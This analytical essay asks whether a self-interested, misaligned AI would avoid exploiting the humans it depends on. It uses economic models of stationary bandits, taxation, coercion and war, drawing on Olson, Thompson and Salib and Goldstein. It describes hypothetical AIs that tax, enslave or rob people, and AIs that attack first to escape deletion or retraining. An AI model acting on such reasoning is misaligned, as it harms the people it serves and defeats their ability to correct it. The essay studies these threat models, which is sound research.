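# Would self-interested AI agents avoid exploiting the humans they depend on?

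## The question and the terms it needs

People generate the electricity that AI runs on, make its chips, repair its data centres and pay for all of it. One reply to the fear that advanced AI will ruin humanity is that a capable AI needs people and harming them would cut off what it needs, so a rational AI will not harm them. This argument requires only that the AI know its own interests and act on them, not that anyone succeed in giving it human values.

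*The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, an essay from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, puts the argument bluntly. It says that any AI adaptive enough to seek its own continued existence would know that human extinction meant its own end, because server bills would go unpaid, squirrels would eat through the fibre-optic cables, and nobody would replace broken cooling fans. The AI would also expect people to fight back. Other versions are based on bargaining power. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that where AI complements human work instead of replacing it, people "remain indispensable for value creation" and so keep their bargaining power. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) calls several such statements a hope for enduring mutualism. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners.

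How much the argument proves depends on what its terms mean, and "harm" turns out to be the troublesome one.

### Self-interest, dependence and exploitation

A self-interested agent gives no weight to human welfare for its own sake and chooses whatever best serves its own goal. That goal need not be about the agent. An AI that wants only to make more paperclips, the standard example, is self-interested, and so is one that wants to prove theorems. The definition also doesn't assume that the AI has feelings or desires like ours; Mohseni infers an AI population's preferences from what its members reliably do. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which considers an AI far stronger than any government, the economist Henry Thompson likewise defines a misaligned AI as one that assigns zero weight to human welfare. Alignment is then the degree to which an AI values human welfare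 in its own right. Setting it at zero is deliberately pessimistic. An AI that cared enough about people would treat them well whether or not it needed them, so the argument from dependence would be unnecessary.

An agent's dependence on people is the share of what it can achieve that it would lose if they stopped supplying it. Mohseni defines θ as the fraction of its productivity that an AI keeps once people no longer receive enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure, and dependence as 1 − θ. At θ = 0 the AI can do nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it loses nothing. An AI that could produce a quarter of its output alone has a dependence of 0.75. Dependence can change from year to year. It also covers humanity as a whole, even though an AI that needs the engineers at a chip plant may have no use for most other people.

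Exploitation means using superior power to take from people on terms they would refuse if they safely could. A shopkeeper who agrees to pay protection money because his windows would otherwise be broken is right to pay, though he is still being exploited. In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each side would have if bargaining failed. Mohseni observes that a powerful AI can push people's disagreement point below their pre-AI baseline, which is how well off they were before AI existed. The two sides can then reach a peaceful agreement that both prefer to no agreement but that leaves people worse off than if they had never met the AI. Consent alone therefore does not show that a bargain is fair.

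### Four outcomes

With these terms, "harming people" and "not harming people" come apart into four possible outcomes.

- Destruction: the agent kills people, or leaves them unable to produce anything.
- Over-extraction: it takes at a rate that shrinks what people can produce later.
- Sustainable exploitation: it takes on terms people would refuse if they safely could, but at a rate that leaves them able and willing to go on producing.
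- Fair exchange: it deals with people on terms they would accept even if they could safely refuse.

An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose people produce 100 units a year, and an agent is strong enough to take whatever it likes. It could seize everything, including food and seed corn, which yields 100 units once and nothing afterwards. It could take 60 units in the first year, leaving people so short of food and tools that both their output and the agent's takings fall by a tenth every year. It could take 40 units a year indefinitely, leaving people just enough to sustain their output. Or it could trade, and gain 15 units a year after paying for what it gets.

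After ten years, the agent has gained 100 units from destruction, about 391 from over-extraction, 400 from sustainable exploitation and 150 from fair exchange. Destruction yields the least, so this agent has no reason to wipe anyone out, which is what the argument from dependence was meant to show. But people would choose fair exchange, which yields the agent far less than over-extraction or sustainable exploitation.

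The problem is the middle step, the claim that harming people cuts off what the agent needs. Destruction cuts it off entirely, and over-extraction does so gradually, which may or may not matter to the agent. Sustainable exploitation does not cut it off at all.

Some people who make the argument concede this. Thompson, who is optimistic about avoiding catastrophe, argues that a superintelligence that enslaved humanity would be a "rational slave-owner", providing food, healthcare and education to the extent that these raise the long-run value of what it extracts. He concludes that self-interest would shield people from gratuitous cruelty. This protection is real but narrow, because it does not cover cruelty that raises output. The Mercatus Center essay predicts from the unpaid server bills that an AI would choose to be a "cruel optimizer—not a perfect destroyer", and warns of the domestication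 of human beings.

### From Butler to "They Will Need Us"

The debate began with a comparison to domestication. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter of 13 June 1863 to the *Press* in Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler, writing as Cellarius, argues that people are creating their own successors. He predicts that man will become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and will probably be better off for it. Butler reasons that people on the whole treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep kindly, and that machines will treat people the same way because their existence will depend on ours. He says they will need people to feed them, mend them when they are sick, deliver their young and work up their dead into new machines. He adds that if every animal in Britain died and foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be terrible, and that machines would fare as badly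 or worse without people.

People who cite the letter as a reassurance tend to leave out two things. Butler says the machines' dependence is complete only until they can reproduce themselves, and he expects people to help them towards that because human interest lies in the same direction. He also does not find his own prediction comforting, and ends the letter with a call for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. However seriously he meant this (he later became known as a satirist, and returned to the subject of machines in *Erewhon*), he saw no contradiction between kind treatment and servitude. The sheep in his comparison still go to the butcher. In the terms above, his machines practise sustainable exploitation while treating people kindly.

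Nearly 150 years later, the published case had hardly grown. In 2012 the researcher Kaj Sotala was drafting a survey of responses to AI risk, with a category for the claim that "They Will Need Us". He had two sources for it, one of them Butler, and he asked online for more. He wanted arguments that an AI would lose something essentially irreplaceable by destroying humanity, a narrower claim than the familiar one that it might benefit from trading with people. One respondent warned him that citing a text so old would look like setting up a straw man.

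Another passed on two reasons that Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer, had given in an interview. Vinge said that life is like tangled computer code, where it is very hard to remove every dependency. He also said that people are a kind of backup, because if all the machines vanished, humanity would in time build up to them again. Both reasons have some force against destroying humanity. The dependencies give an AI reason to be careful, but only until it has untangled them. The need for a backup gives it reason to keep some people alive, but they could be few and unhappy. One reply in the same discussion said that needing humans is not the same as a good outcome, and added that the malign superintelligence in one of Vinge's novels also needed thinking creatures.

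The finished survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, lists the reasons that various writers have given for doing nothing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. "They will need us" is not among them. The closest argument in its discussion of legal and economic controls is that an AGI would gain more by trading with people than by hurting them. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that this assumes the AGI has neither the will nor the opportunity to eliminate people and replace them with a better trading partner. Their example, from the economic historian Gregory Clark, is the horse, one of Butler's animals. Britain had 3.25 million working horses at the peak in 1901 but fewer than two million by 1924, when the internal combustion engine was doing much of their work. Clark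 observes that every horse could have kept a job at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed.

### Why almost any goal makes resources useful

The standard reason to expect an AI with an arbitrary goal to care about human output is that many different goals need the same means. Making paperclips takes metal and energy, and proving theorems takes computing power, which takes chips and energy. Cleaning a factory takes equipment and supplies, and a cleaning robot that can gather them is more likely to finish the job. So an agent that works out how to reach its goal will usually decide to acquire resources as a step towards it, even if no one asked it to. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Sotala and Yampolskiy, following the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, say that extra resources help with nearly any set of goals.

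Mohseni limits the claim to open-ended goals, which more resources can always advance. An AI that wanted exactly one hundred paperclips could stop at one hundred, or perhaps keep a modest reserve in case of accidents. Most of the debate assumes open-ended goals, which are the hard case.

The usefulness of resources both supports and weakens the argument from dependence. It gives a paperclip-maker a stake in human productivity, since people who mine zinc are worth more to it than people who don't. But the paperclip-maker could also use whatever people keep, so it has a reason to take that too. In the example above, people keep 60 of their 100 units under sustainable exploitation because taking more would reduce later output. If the agent found a way to get the same output while leaving them only 50, it would do so.

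### What a future payment is worth today

Whether the agent should prefer 60 units now and less later or 40 units every year depends on how it values the future. The ten-year cutoff was arbitrary. Economists compare such streams by their present value, the single sum today that the agent would value as much as the whole stream.

Let r be the return the agent could earn by putting a unit to use elsewhere for one period. A unit that arrives a period from now is then worth δ = 1/(1+r) today, because δ units invested now would grow into one. This δ is the discount factor. It lies between 0 and 1, and a patient agent's is close to 1. A payment T that arrives now and in every later period is worth

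V = T + δT + δ²T + …

Everything after the first term is the same stream starting one period later, so it is worth δV. Therefore V = T + δV, which gives V = T/(1−δ). Thompson uses this formula to compare an AI that always trades with one that always taxes.

At r = 5 per cent a year, δ is about 0.952 and 1/(1−δ) is 21. Taking 40 units every year is therefore worth 40 × 21 = 840 units today. In the shrinking stream, the agent takes 60 units in the first year and a tenth less each year after that. The formula becomes T/(1−0.9δ), and the stream is worth 420 units today. The table compares these figures with those for a much less patient agent.

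| Outcome | What the agent gets | Value today at r = 5% | Value today at r = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | 100 once | 100 | 100 |
| Over-extraction | 60, falling by a tenth each year | 420 | 214 |
| Sustainable exploitation | 40 every year | 840 | 200 |
| Fair exchange | 15 every year | 315 | 75 |

The patient agent prefers sustainable exploitation by a wide margin, while the impatient one prefers over-extraction. The preference switches at r = 20 per cent. Neither agent chooses destruction, although the impatient one prefers it to fair exchange. Greater patience never makes fair exchange better for the agent than sustainable exploitation, because it multiplies their payoffs of 15 and 40 by the same number. For fair exchange to come out ahead, something else has to change the payoffs, such as a law the agent cannot evade or people producing much more when they keep more of what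 they make.

### Where the views divide

This arithmetic leads to four views of how a self-interested AI would behave. The first is that a patient AI would limit what it takes, like the economist Mancur Olson's "stationary bandit", who taxes the same people year after year and leaves them more than a raider would. The second is that trade under law might make fair dealing the most profitable course, even for an agent that cares nothing for its partners. The third, less hopeful view is that an AI can gain more by exhausting people than by sustaining them, as the impatient agent in the table did. The fourth is that all these calculations are temporary, because they hold only while the AI still needs somebody.

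Which of these views fits advanced AI is largely a factual question. It depends on how patient AI agents would be, how long they will need people, and whether they will need most people or only a few. Human rulers, slave-owners and fishing fleets have faced versions of the same choice, and there are records of what they did. Evidence is also starting to accumulate from AI agents already in use, which depend on people for nearly everything.

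## The view that a patient predator restrains itself

The most fully developed case for restraint comes from the economics of dictatorship, which also assumes a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, arrived at it while reading about a Chinese warlord. In the 1920s warlords controlled much of China, taxed the people in their territories heavily and kept much of the money for themselves. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress bandits and defeated a roving band led by a man called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson wanted to know why people would prefer a thief who stays to thieves who soon move on.

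### Why a bandit who stays takes less

A roving bandit takes all he can carry, since anything he leaves will go to the next gang. People who expect such visits plant, save and build very little, and soon there is little to steal. If a bandit instead settles down, keeps other thieves out and takes only a fixed share, his subjects have a reason to produce more, and his share of the larger output is worth more than all of the smaller one. He also has a reason to stop anyone from killing or maiming his subjects, because each of them pays tax. Olson calls this stake in the territory's total output an encompassing interest.

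Taking a share of his subjects' income also gives the bandit a reason to spend money on them. Suppose he takes a third. An irrigation canal that raises their income by 300 brings him 100, so he will build it if it costs less than 100. He keeps spending on order, roads and other public goods until the last unit he spends raises total income by three units, of which he gets one back. A society that built its own canals would keep spending until the last unit raised income by only one. The bandit therefore provides less than people would like, though Olson points out that the gain over violent anarchy can still be colossal.

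Olson and Martin McGuire published a formal model of this in 1996, and Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate it compactly. Let t be the tax rate, G what the ruler spends on public goods, and Y the output, which rises with G and falls with t because heavier taxes discourage work. The ruler chooses t and G to maximise what he has left:

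tY − G

The dictator raises the tax rate t until a further small increase would lose as much revenue through lower output Y as it gained through the higher rate, which happens where Y + t(∂Y/∂t) = 0. He increases spending on public goods, G, until the last unit raises output by 1/t, or t(∂Y/∂G) = 1. At a tax rate of one third, that increase is three units, as in Olson's example. The model includes no goodwill, yet in it even the most rapacious dictator will invest in his economy, provided he expects his government to endure.

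Olson compares a bandit who settles down to rule with a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than with a wolf that preys on elk. The comparison resembles Samuel Butler's picture of people as the machines' livestock. Olson acknowledges that the self-interest that makes the bandit settle down also makes him take as much from his subjects as he can, up to the point where taking more would leave him worse off.

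The restraint also depends on how far ahead the ruler looks. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and earns 10 a year, half of which goes to the ruler in tax. Leaving interest aside, a ruler who expects to last fifty years would collect 250, so he does better by leaving the mill with its owner. One who expects to last only ten years would collect 50, so he does better by confiscating it. Olson's rule is that an autocrat gains by seizing any asset whose tax yield over his remaining time in power is less than its total value. An autocrat with no reason to think about the future behaves like the roving bandit White Wolf.

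### Thompson's games: when people can punish theft

Thompson applies this reasoning to a superintelligent AI. He released the first version of his paper in November 2025 and a revision in June 2026. The economics blog Marginal Revolution shared the first version in a post titled *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, presenting it as a serious model of AI doom but cautioning that no single paper should count as the final word.

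In Thompson's running example, an AI that wants to make paperclips needs zinc, which people own. The AI can buy it or take it. Thompson analyses four games, and in each one people have lost another means of defending themselves.

The sanctions game has two players, the AI and humanity, which acts through a government. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. People then either punish the AI or do nothing. If the AI buys, it gets a payoff E (for exchange) and people get their best outcome. If it steals and people do nothing, it gets S, which is more than E because it paid nothing, and people suffer a harm H. If people punish the theft, they recover the zinc at a cost C, and the AI loses P. The punishment could be a fine, a cap on its electricity or computing power, loss of internet access, or forfeiture of a bond it had posted.

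Thompson solves the game backwards, starting with how people respond to a theft. If punishing the AI would hurt them less than the theft did (C < H), they will punish it, and an AI that foresees this will buy the zinc. If punishing would hurt them more, they won't punish, and the AI will steal. So a misaligned AI obeys the law only when the threat of enforcement is credible.

This allows small thefts. If a data centre's users would lose 30 units by its being shut off, the AI can take 29 without consequences. Thompson accepts this and compares it to how societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. A government might still punish a small theft at a loss to discourage the next one, but a game with only one round has no later thefts to discourage.

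### When people can leave

In the rivals game, the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but other AIs of equal strength control the neighbouring territory. The game repeats forever. In each period the AI buys, steals, or "skims", taking less than everything so that people have no reason to leave. People then stay put, attempt a futile sanction, or move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory.

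In each period, the AI gets S if it steals, T if it skims, and E if it buys. Once people have moved production away, it can take only s per period. Thompson ranks these payoffs S > T > s > E. People do best when the AI buys, less well when it skims, worse when they have fled, and worst when they stay and let it take everything. They follow a grim trigger strategy, which means they leave permanently after a single theft.

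An AI that skims in every period gets a stream worth T/(1−δ), by the formula for a constant payment. An AI that steals gets S now and s in every later period, which is worth S + δs/(1−δ). It therefore skims if

T/(1−δ) ≥ S + δs/(1−δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives T ≥ (1−δ)S + δs, and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is what the AI gains today by stealing instead of skimming. The left-hand side is the drop in its takings from S to s, discounted by one period. Dividing both sides by S − s gives the minimum level of patience, δ ≥ (S−T)/(S−s).

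Thompson describes the result as a "market for theft", in which AIs keep people by taking less from them. But people gain by leaving only if the rival takes less than their current AI does. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc, be more benevolent or be better at stealing. If every AI takes the same amount, people have no credible threat to leave.

### When there is nowhere to go

People may have no alternative, because the AIs collude or one of them is far stronger than the rest. In the monopolist game, people make no choices. The AI can buy, steal or tax. A tax gives people nothing in return but leaves them enough to make production worthwhile. The AI's payoffs rank as before, with T now standing for the tax. Its takings still fall to s after a theft, this time because people who have lost everything have little reason, and perhaps little means, to keep producing.

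The condition for restraint is therefore also the same. Suppose the AI can either take 100 units from people once and then 5 per period from what remains, or tax them 30 units per period indefinitely. It will tax if its discount factor is above (100 − 30)/(100 − 5) = 70/95, or about 0.74, which means that it could earn less than about 36 per cent per period by putting its resources to other uses. At a return of 5 per cent, the tax is worth 630 units today and stripping is worth 200. At 50 per cent, the tax is worth 90 and stripping is worth 110.

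The threshold is sensitive to the numbers chosen. If the sustainable tax yields only 10 units, the AI needs a discount factor of about 0.95 to restrain itself, and a return of 6 per cent elsewhere is enough to make it take everything people have. If people go on yielding 20 units per period after losing everything, the threshold rises from 0.74 to 0.875, so those who will keep working however badly the AI treats them have the weakest protection.

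Whether the AI steals also depends on the length of a period, which is the time people take to reduce their output after a theft. If they take ten years and the three payoffs keep the same proportions, an AI that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year has a discount factor of only 0.61 per period, so it steals.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet the threshold easily because an AI that can restore itself from backups has no natural lifespan, a claim that needs separate examination. If he is right, the AI rules as a "rational autocrat". He adds that it might commit itself to a fixed tax schedule or a hard cap on its share, since people invest more when they know what they will keep.

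Olson had already pointed out that no court can hold an autocrat to such promises, because an autocrat can by definition overrule every court. His subjects know this, so they invest less than they would if they could trust him. An AI stronger than every government would have the same problem. Even if it intended to take 30 units a period forever, people who doubted it would hide or consume what they might have invested. If their caution reduced the sustainable tax to 20 units, the threshold would rise to 0.84, which would make the theft they feared more likely.

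### When the AI comes only once

In the remaining game, an AI cannot count on a next period, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same zinc. Thompson takes the idea from Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), which uses the reports of about twenty European travellers to study trade in late precolonial west central Africa. Caravans of middlemen, typically 70 or 80 strong, went inland to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They controlled the supply of firearms and so usually outgunned the villages they visited. The villagers could not follow the caravans to the coast to recover stolen goods, and they could not move away. Refusing to trade with a violent caravan was useless, since it could take what it wanted.

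The villagers did control how much they produced. A village with a store of ivory was worth robbing, while one that produced little more than it consumed was hardly worth the journey. Leeson argues that producers used credit to make trade more profitable than plunder for the middlemen. Producers also demanded tribute from travelling traders, which he interprets as a premium for the risk of dealing with them.

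In Thompson's version, people move first, producing either a large surplus of zinc or only enough for their own use. The AI then steals from them, trades with them or ignores them. If they have produced a surplus, it steals, because that gives it the highest payoff. If they have produced only enough for themselves, there is almost nothing to steal, and the AI would do better to use its energy and computing power elsewhere. But it can also pay them in advance for zinc they'll make later. Thompson ranks the AI's payoffs S > E > I > s, where S is what it gets by stealing a surplus, E is the value of the zinc it buys, I is what it gets by ignoring people, and s is what it gets by robbing them when they produce only enough for themselves.

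The zinc arrives after a delay, so its value today is βE, where β is the discount factor for the delay. The AI pays in advance if βE ≥ I, or β ≥ I/E. With invented payoffs of 20 for bought zinc (E) and 15 for ignoring people (I), β must be at least 0.75. People honour the deal because the AI would otherwise seize whatever they had left. If the AI is too impatient to pay, it leaves them alone and they live at subsistence. People foresee that the AI would steal any surplus, so they never produce one without payment, and the AI doesn't steal in either case.

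Thompson concludes that misalignment and overwhelming strength are not enough to produce a catastrophe. He argues that unrestrained predation also requires enforcement, exit and patience all to fail, meaning that people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. If any one of the three is strong enough, he says, the AI will not confiscate everything.

His algebra supports a slightly weaker claim. Credible enforcement protects people from even the most impatient AI, and a sufficiently patient AI will not exploit them even when they are powerless. The option to leave protects them less on its own. In the rivals game, an impatient AI takes everything before people flee, so leaving spares them only further thefts, and only if the rival is less greedy. The prospect of their leaving also lowers s, so a less patient AI will hold back. With S at 100 and T at 30, the patience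 an AI needs to hold back falls from 0.875 when s is 20 to 0.70 when s is zero, but an AI less patient than that still steals.

### How much a restrained AI leaves

In Thompson's games the tax T can be any amount between s and S, so they cannot show how well people would live under it. The model of the revenue-maximising ruler can, once it includes an assumption about how people respond to taxes. Leave public goods aside for the moment, set output without any tax at 1, and suppose that it varies with the share people keep:

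Y = (1−t)^ε

The exponent ε measures how strongly people respond. If the AI takes half of everything, output falls by half when ε is 1, but by only 16 per cent when ε is 0.25. The AI's revenue is t(1−t)^ε. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1−t)^ε = εt(1−t)^(ε−1), which simplifies to 1 − t = εt. The revenue-maximising tax is therefore

t = 1/(1+ε)

| Response, ε | Tax rate | Output (100 without tax) | The AI takes | People keep |
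|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 44.4 | 14.8 | 29.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 66.9 | 53.5 | 13.4 |

At ε = 1 people keep a quarter of their former output, and at ε = 0.25 they keep about 13 per cent. People who respond more strongly pay a lower rate, but their output also falls further. Under this formula they never keep more than about 37 per cent, however large ε becomes. These values of ε are illustrative, since nobody has measured how people would respond to an AI that taxed them. All of these outcomes still count as restraint, because the AI takes exactly as much as a rational autocrat would and could go on doing so for ever.

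The best reply on Thompson's side is that an AI could also make people far more productive. Because it takes a share of output, it would gain from curing diseases and designing better machines, just as Olson's bandit gains from canals. The higher its tax rate, the more reason it has to invest. At a rate of 80 per cent, the AI keeps investing until the last unit it spends adds 1.25 units of output, while at 50 per cent it stops when the last unit adds 2. To return people to their pre-AI baseline, it would have to multiply output by four when ε is 1 and by about seven and a half when ε is 0.25. A superintelligence might exceed those multiples, and people would then be better off than before AI existed, though still paying a tax that they would refuse if they safely could.

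Olson's comparison with democracy helps explain why the tax is so high. Suppose the revenue-maximising rate is one third, and a ruling majority earns a third of the nation's income in the market. The last dollar of tax lowers national income by three dollars. An autocrat who collects that dollar loses a dollar of revenue on the lost income, so he breaks even. The majority also loses a dollar of its own earnings, so it prefers a lower tax. In McGuire and Olson's model, a ruling group with a large enough share of market income takes nothing for itself and treats everyone else as well as it treats its own members. A self-interested AI is at the autocrat's end of this range, because it values what people keep only as a means to later output.

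Having several AIs can make the tax worse. In Thompson's game, each rival has its own territory and people choose between them. But Azfar and McGuire note that when warlords compete to tax the same population, they and their subjects all do worse than under a single autocrat. In the formula above, with ε at 1, a single AI takes 50 per cent. If two AIs tax the same people and neither cares what its tax does to the other's revenue, each settles on a rate of one third. Output falls from 50 to 33, the AIs collect 22 between them instead of 25, and people keep 11 instead of 25. With ten such AIs, people keep less than 1. Open conflict adds to the damage because, as Olson observes, a ruler who may soon lose a territory has a shorter horizon there.

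Azfar and McGuire's main result bears on what a human government could do under an AI that taxes people. They imagine an autocrat who allows a province its own government, which acts entirely in its citizens' interests and may tax and spend as it likes. They show that this government would neither tax nor spend. The autocrat's tax is already higher than a benevolent government would choose, so any further tax would harm citizens more than the public goods it paid for would help them. The provincial government would prefer to lower the autocrat's tax, but it cannot. The result assumes that the two governments supply interchangeable public goods. If that were true of an AI and human governments, the AI would not need to abolish those governments, because they would stop taxing and spending in order to serve their own voters.

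### Forced labour and the credit game

Thompson regards enslavement as another case of the monopolist game. In economic terms, an enslaver has a property right to what another person produces and doesn't pay the market price for it. An AI that enslaved people would decide how much to spend on their upkeep in the same way that a taxing AI decides how much to leave them. But a slave-owner can also force people to work, which the AI in Thompson's games never does.

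*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer with that power. The employer first buys a quantity g of "guns", at a cost that rises with g. Guns stand for any means of coercion, including guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favor him. He then offers a worker a contract that sets a wage or a punishment depending on whether the work succeeds. If she refuses, she gets what she could have elsewhere (her outside option) minus g. If she accepts, she decides how hard to work. Guns make refusal worse for her, so she'll accept terms she would otherwise reject, but they don't directly make her more productive.

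In this model, coercion makes people work harder but always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker, because the employer spends real resources on transferring wealth to himself. Employers use the most coercion on people with the poorest outside options, because in the model those people work hardest. To get high effort, an employer must reward success, and the harder people work, the more often he has to pay. Force lets him cut those payments, so it saves him most on the people who work hardest. More productive employers use more coercion for the same reason. Coerced workers can earn nearly as much as comparable free workers while being much worse off, so the food and healthcare that Thompson expects a rational slave-owner to provide would be poor evidence of how well people were doing.

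All this weakens the credit game. People in that game can protect themselves only by threatening to produce no more than they need, which works because Thompson's AI can steal zinc but cannot make anyone dig for it. Suppose that living at subsistence is worth 10 units to people, and the AI threatens anyone who refuses to work with a punishment that leaves them 8 units worse off. They will now work for anything worth more than 2, after allowing for the effort, so the AI need not pay them a fair price in advance. Coercion would take resources, but presumably few for an AI strong enough to ignore every government on Earth. Leeson's own sources describe caravans that took slaves as well as goods.

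The AI in the credit game also takes nothing back if people keep their side of the deal. But once it has the zinc, it is still much stronger than they are and has no later round to worry about, so it could seize whatever remains of the advance. Food or medicine would be fairly safe as payment, because people would already have used it. Machines would be less safe, and the AI could wipe out payment in a currency it controlled. People who foresaw this would accept only what they could consume at once, or would go back to subsistence.

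Thompson also ranks trade differently from game to game. In the rivals and monopolist games, buying zinc is worth less to the AI than robbing people who have almost nothing left, while in the credit game it is worth more. If the credit game used the lower ranking, the AI would never pay in advance. Using the ranking S > T > E > I > s in all three games would fix the inconsistency without changing their outcomes, because the results for taxation require only that a tax be worth more to the AI than either trade or what it can take after an earlier theft.

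With that ranking, though, the AI trades in the credit game only because it cannot tax. Thompson rules out taxation there because the game has a single round. An AI that could stay would prefer T to E and would tax. He says that people's welfare worsens with each game, but his payoffs imply that people do better with an AI that visits once and pays them than with one that stays and taxes them forever. Feng's subjects found the reverse.

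Acemoglu and Wolitzky give one reason to think that withholding could still work. Workers who expect coercion avoid acquiring skills that would make them more valuable to a coercive employer, because more valuable workers attract more coercion. They suggest this is why coercion has been common in work that needs effort but little skill, and rare in work that needs care or skills particular to one employer. An AI that depended on the engineers in a chip plant might therefore have to pay them properly, but the zinc miners would have less reason to expect this because their work needs less skill.

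### What the tax model takes for granted

Like the ruler in the tax model, Thompson's AI leaves people something because taking more would discourage them from producing. That reason disappears if the AI can take more without discouraging them. Azfar and McGuire observe that an ideal tax would be a lump sum, a fixed amount that doesn't depend on how much a person produces. It wouldn't discourage extra work, because the person would keep everything beyond that amount. They add that no society can rely on such taxes. One difficulty is that a ruler rarely knows how much each subject could pay.

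Rulers can take less from their subjects when they know less about them, and a superintelligence would know more than human rulers do. An AI that monitored everyone closely might know enough to set each person a quota and leave them just enough to make working worthwhile. People could then end up worse off than the table suggests, even while producing more. Olson points to a crude precedent in the Soviet Union, where Stalin taxed different parts of people's earnings at different implicit rates and so obtained a larger share of national output for the state than any earlier regime had.

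Thompson also treats humanity as a single player. This simplification matters little in the credit game, because each producer who expects robbery has their own reason to produce less. It matters more when people have to act together against the AI. Olson argues that in a population of a million, anyone who resists bears the whole burden and receives about a millionth of the benefit. He concludes that people will not overthrow an autocrat merely because they would all gain by it. The sanctions game avoids this problem by assuming a government that can already act for everyone.

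The AI in all these models also cares about people only as a source of revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson makes his stationary bandit too much of a profit-maximiser, and offers Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. A self-interested AI would not harm people out of malice or ideology, but it might still have goals that conflict with maximising revenue. People rich enough to pay a large tax may also be rich enough to build a rival AI or cut off this one's power. An AI that took this danger seriously could prefer poor, harmless people, even though it would collect less from them.

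## The view that trade and law make restraint pay

An AI that taxes people sets the terms alone. A more hopeful view is that people and AIs would agree on terms, because each side has something the other wants and a fight would harm both. People who hold this view expect contracts and courts to govern these dealings. If a court protects people who turn down an offer, they can refuse safely, and whatever they then accept counts as fair exchange.

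### What a fight would cost

The political scientist James Fearon gave the underlying argument its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things both sides value, so there is usually a peaceful division that each would prefer to fighting. The puzzle is why rational enemies ever fail to find it.

Suppose that people and an AI both want the same 100 units of land, power stations and computers. The AI has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever won. The AI can therefore expect 80 − 10 = 70 units from a war, and people can expect 20 − 10 = 10. These are their disagreement points. A war would waste 20 units, so both sides gain from any settlement that gives the AI more than 70 and people more than 10. If they share the 20 units equally, the AI ends up with 80 and people with 20.

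More generally, let p be the AI's chance of winning, a the cost of the war to the AI, and h its cost to people. Both sides prefer a settlement to war if people's share x lies in this range:

100(1−p) − h < x < 100(1−p) + a

The most people can get from a deal is what they would expect to win in a war plus the AI's losses from fighting it. This works without goodwill, even if people are unlikely to win. But if they held all 100 units before the AI arrived, a share of 20 leaves them much worse off than they were.

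Fearon gives three reasons why rational parties fight anyway. They may misjudge or bluff about their strength, be unable to trust each other's promises as the balance of power shifts, or be fighting over something they cannot divide. Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI start-up Mechanize, has argued that none of these is likely to apply between people and AIs. He is probably right about division, since people and AIs can share electricity and computing power in any proportion.

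### Rights that turn a fight into trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that current law pushes people and AIs towards war. They focus mainly on AIs of roughly human ability whose goals differ from their owners'. If a company's AI shares 40 per cent of the company's goals, the company would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. The law treats the AI as property, so the company may delete or retrain it, and the authorities would probably help the company if the AI resisted. The AI couldn't pursue its goal after being deleted, so it has a reason to strike first.

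In their model, each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently. For humans, this includes retraining the AI or shutting it down. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | The AI attacks | The AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People ignore the AI | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the other side holds back, attacking earns 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, fighting back earns 1,000 instead of nothing. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by holding back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

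In Thompson's sanctions game, the AI buys zinc rather than stealing it because it would lose something by stealing. Threats of punishment don't deter an AI that expects its owner to delete it anyway, because it has nothing more to lose.

A legal right not to be deleted doesn't reliably help either. Suppose people respect that right but make the AI work for them. The AI will obey only if it gets more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting back, and people will make this arrangement only if they keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. In the table, a one-sided attack by people yields 5,000, which is enough to give the AI 1,500 and leave people 3,500. If it yielded 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides. The AI would also have reason to doubt people's promise to give it a share, because everything it receives comes out of theirs.

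Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs, like corporations, should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without a court, each side would do better to take what the other supplied and give nothing back, so neither would start. If a court can make whichever side breaks the bargain pay damages, both do better by keeping it. Both gain from the trade because each values what it receives more than what it gives up.

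One large contract not to fight would be worthless, because if the AI broke it by destroying humanity, no court would be left to hear the case. But courts can enforce small contracts, and the two sides can keep making new ones indefinitely. In the model, each side earns 3 from a completed trade, so after 1,667 trades it has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack. An attack ends all trade, so both sides have a reason to keep the peace.

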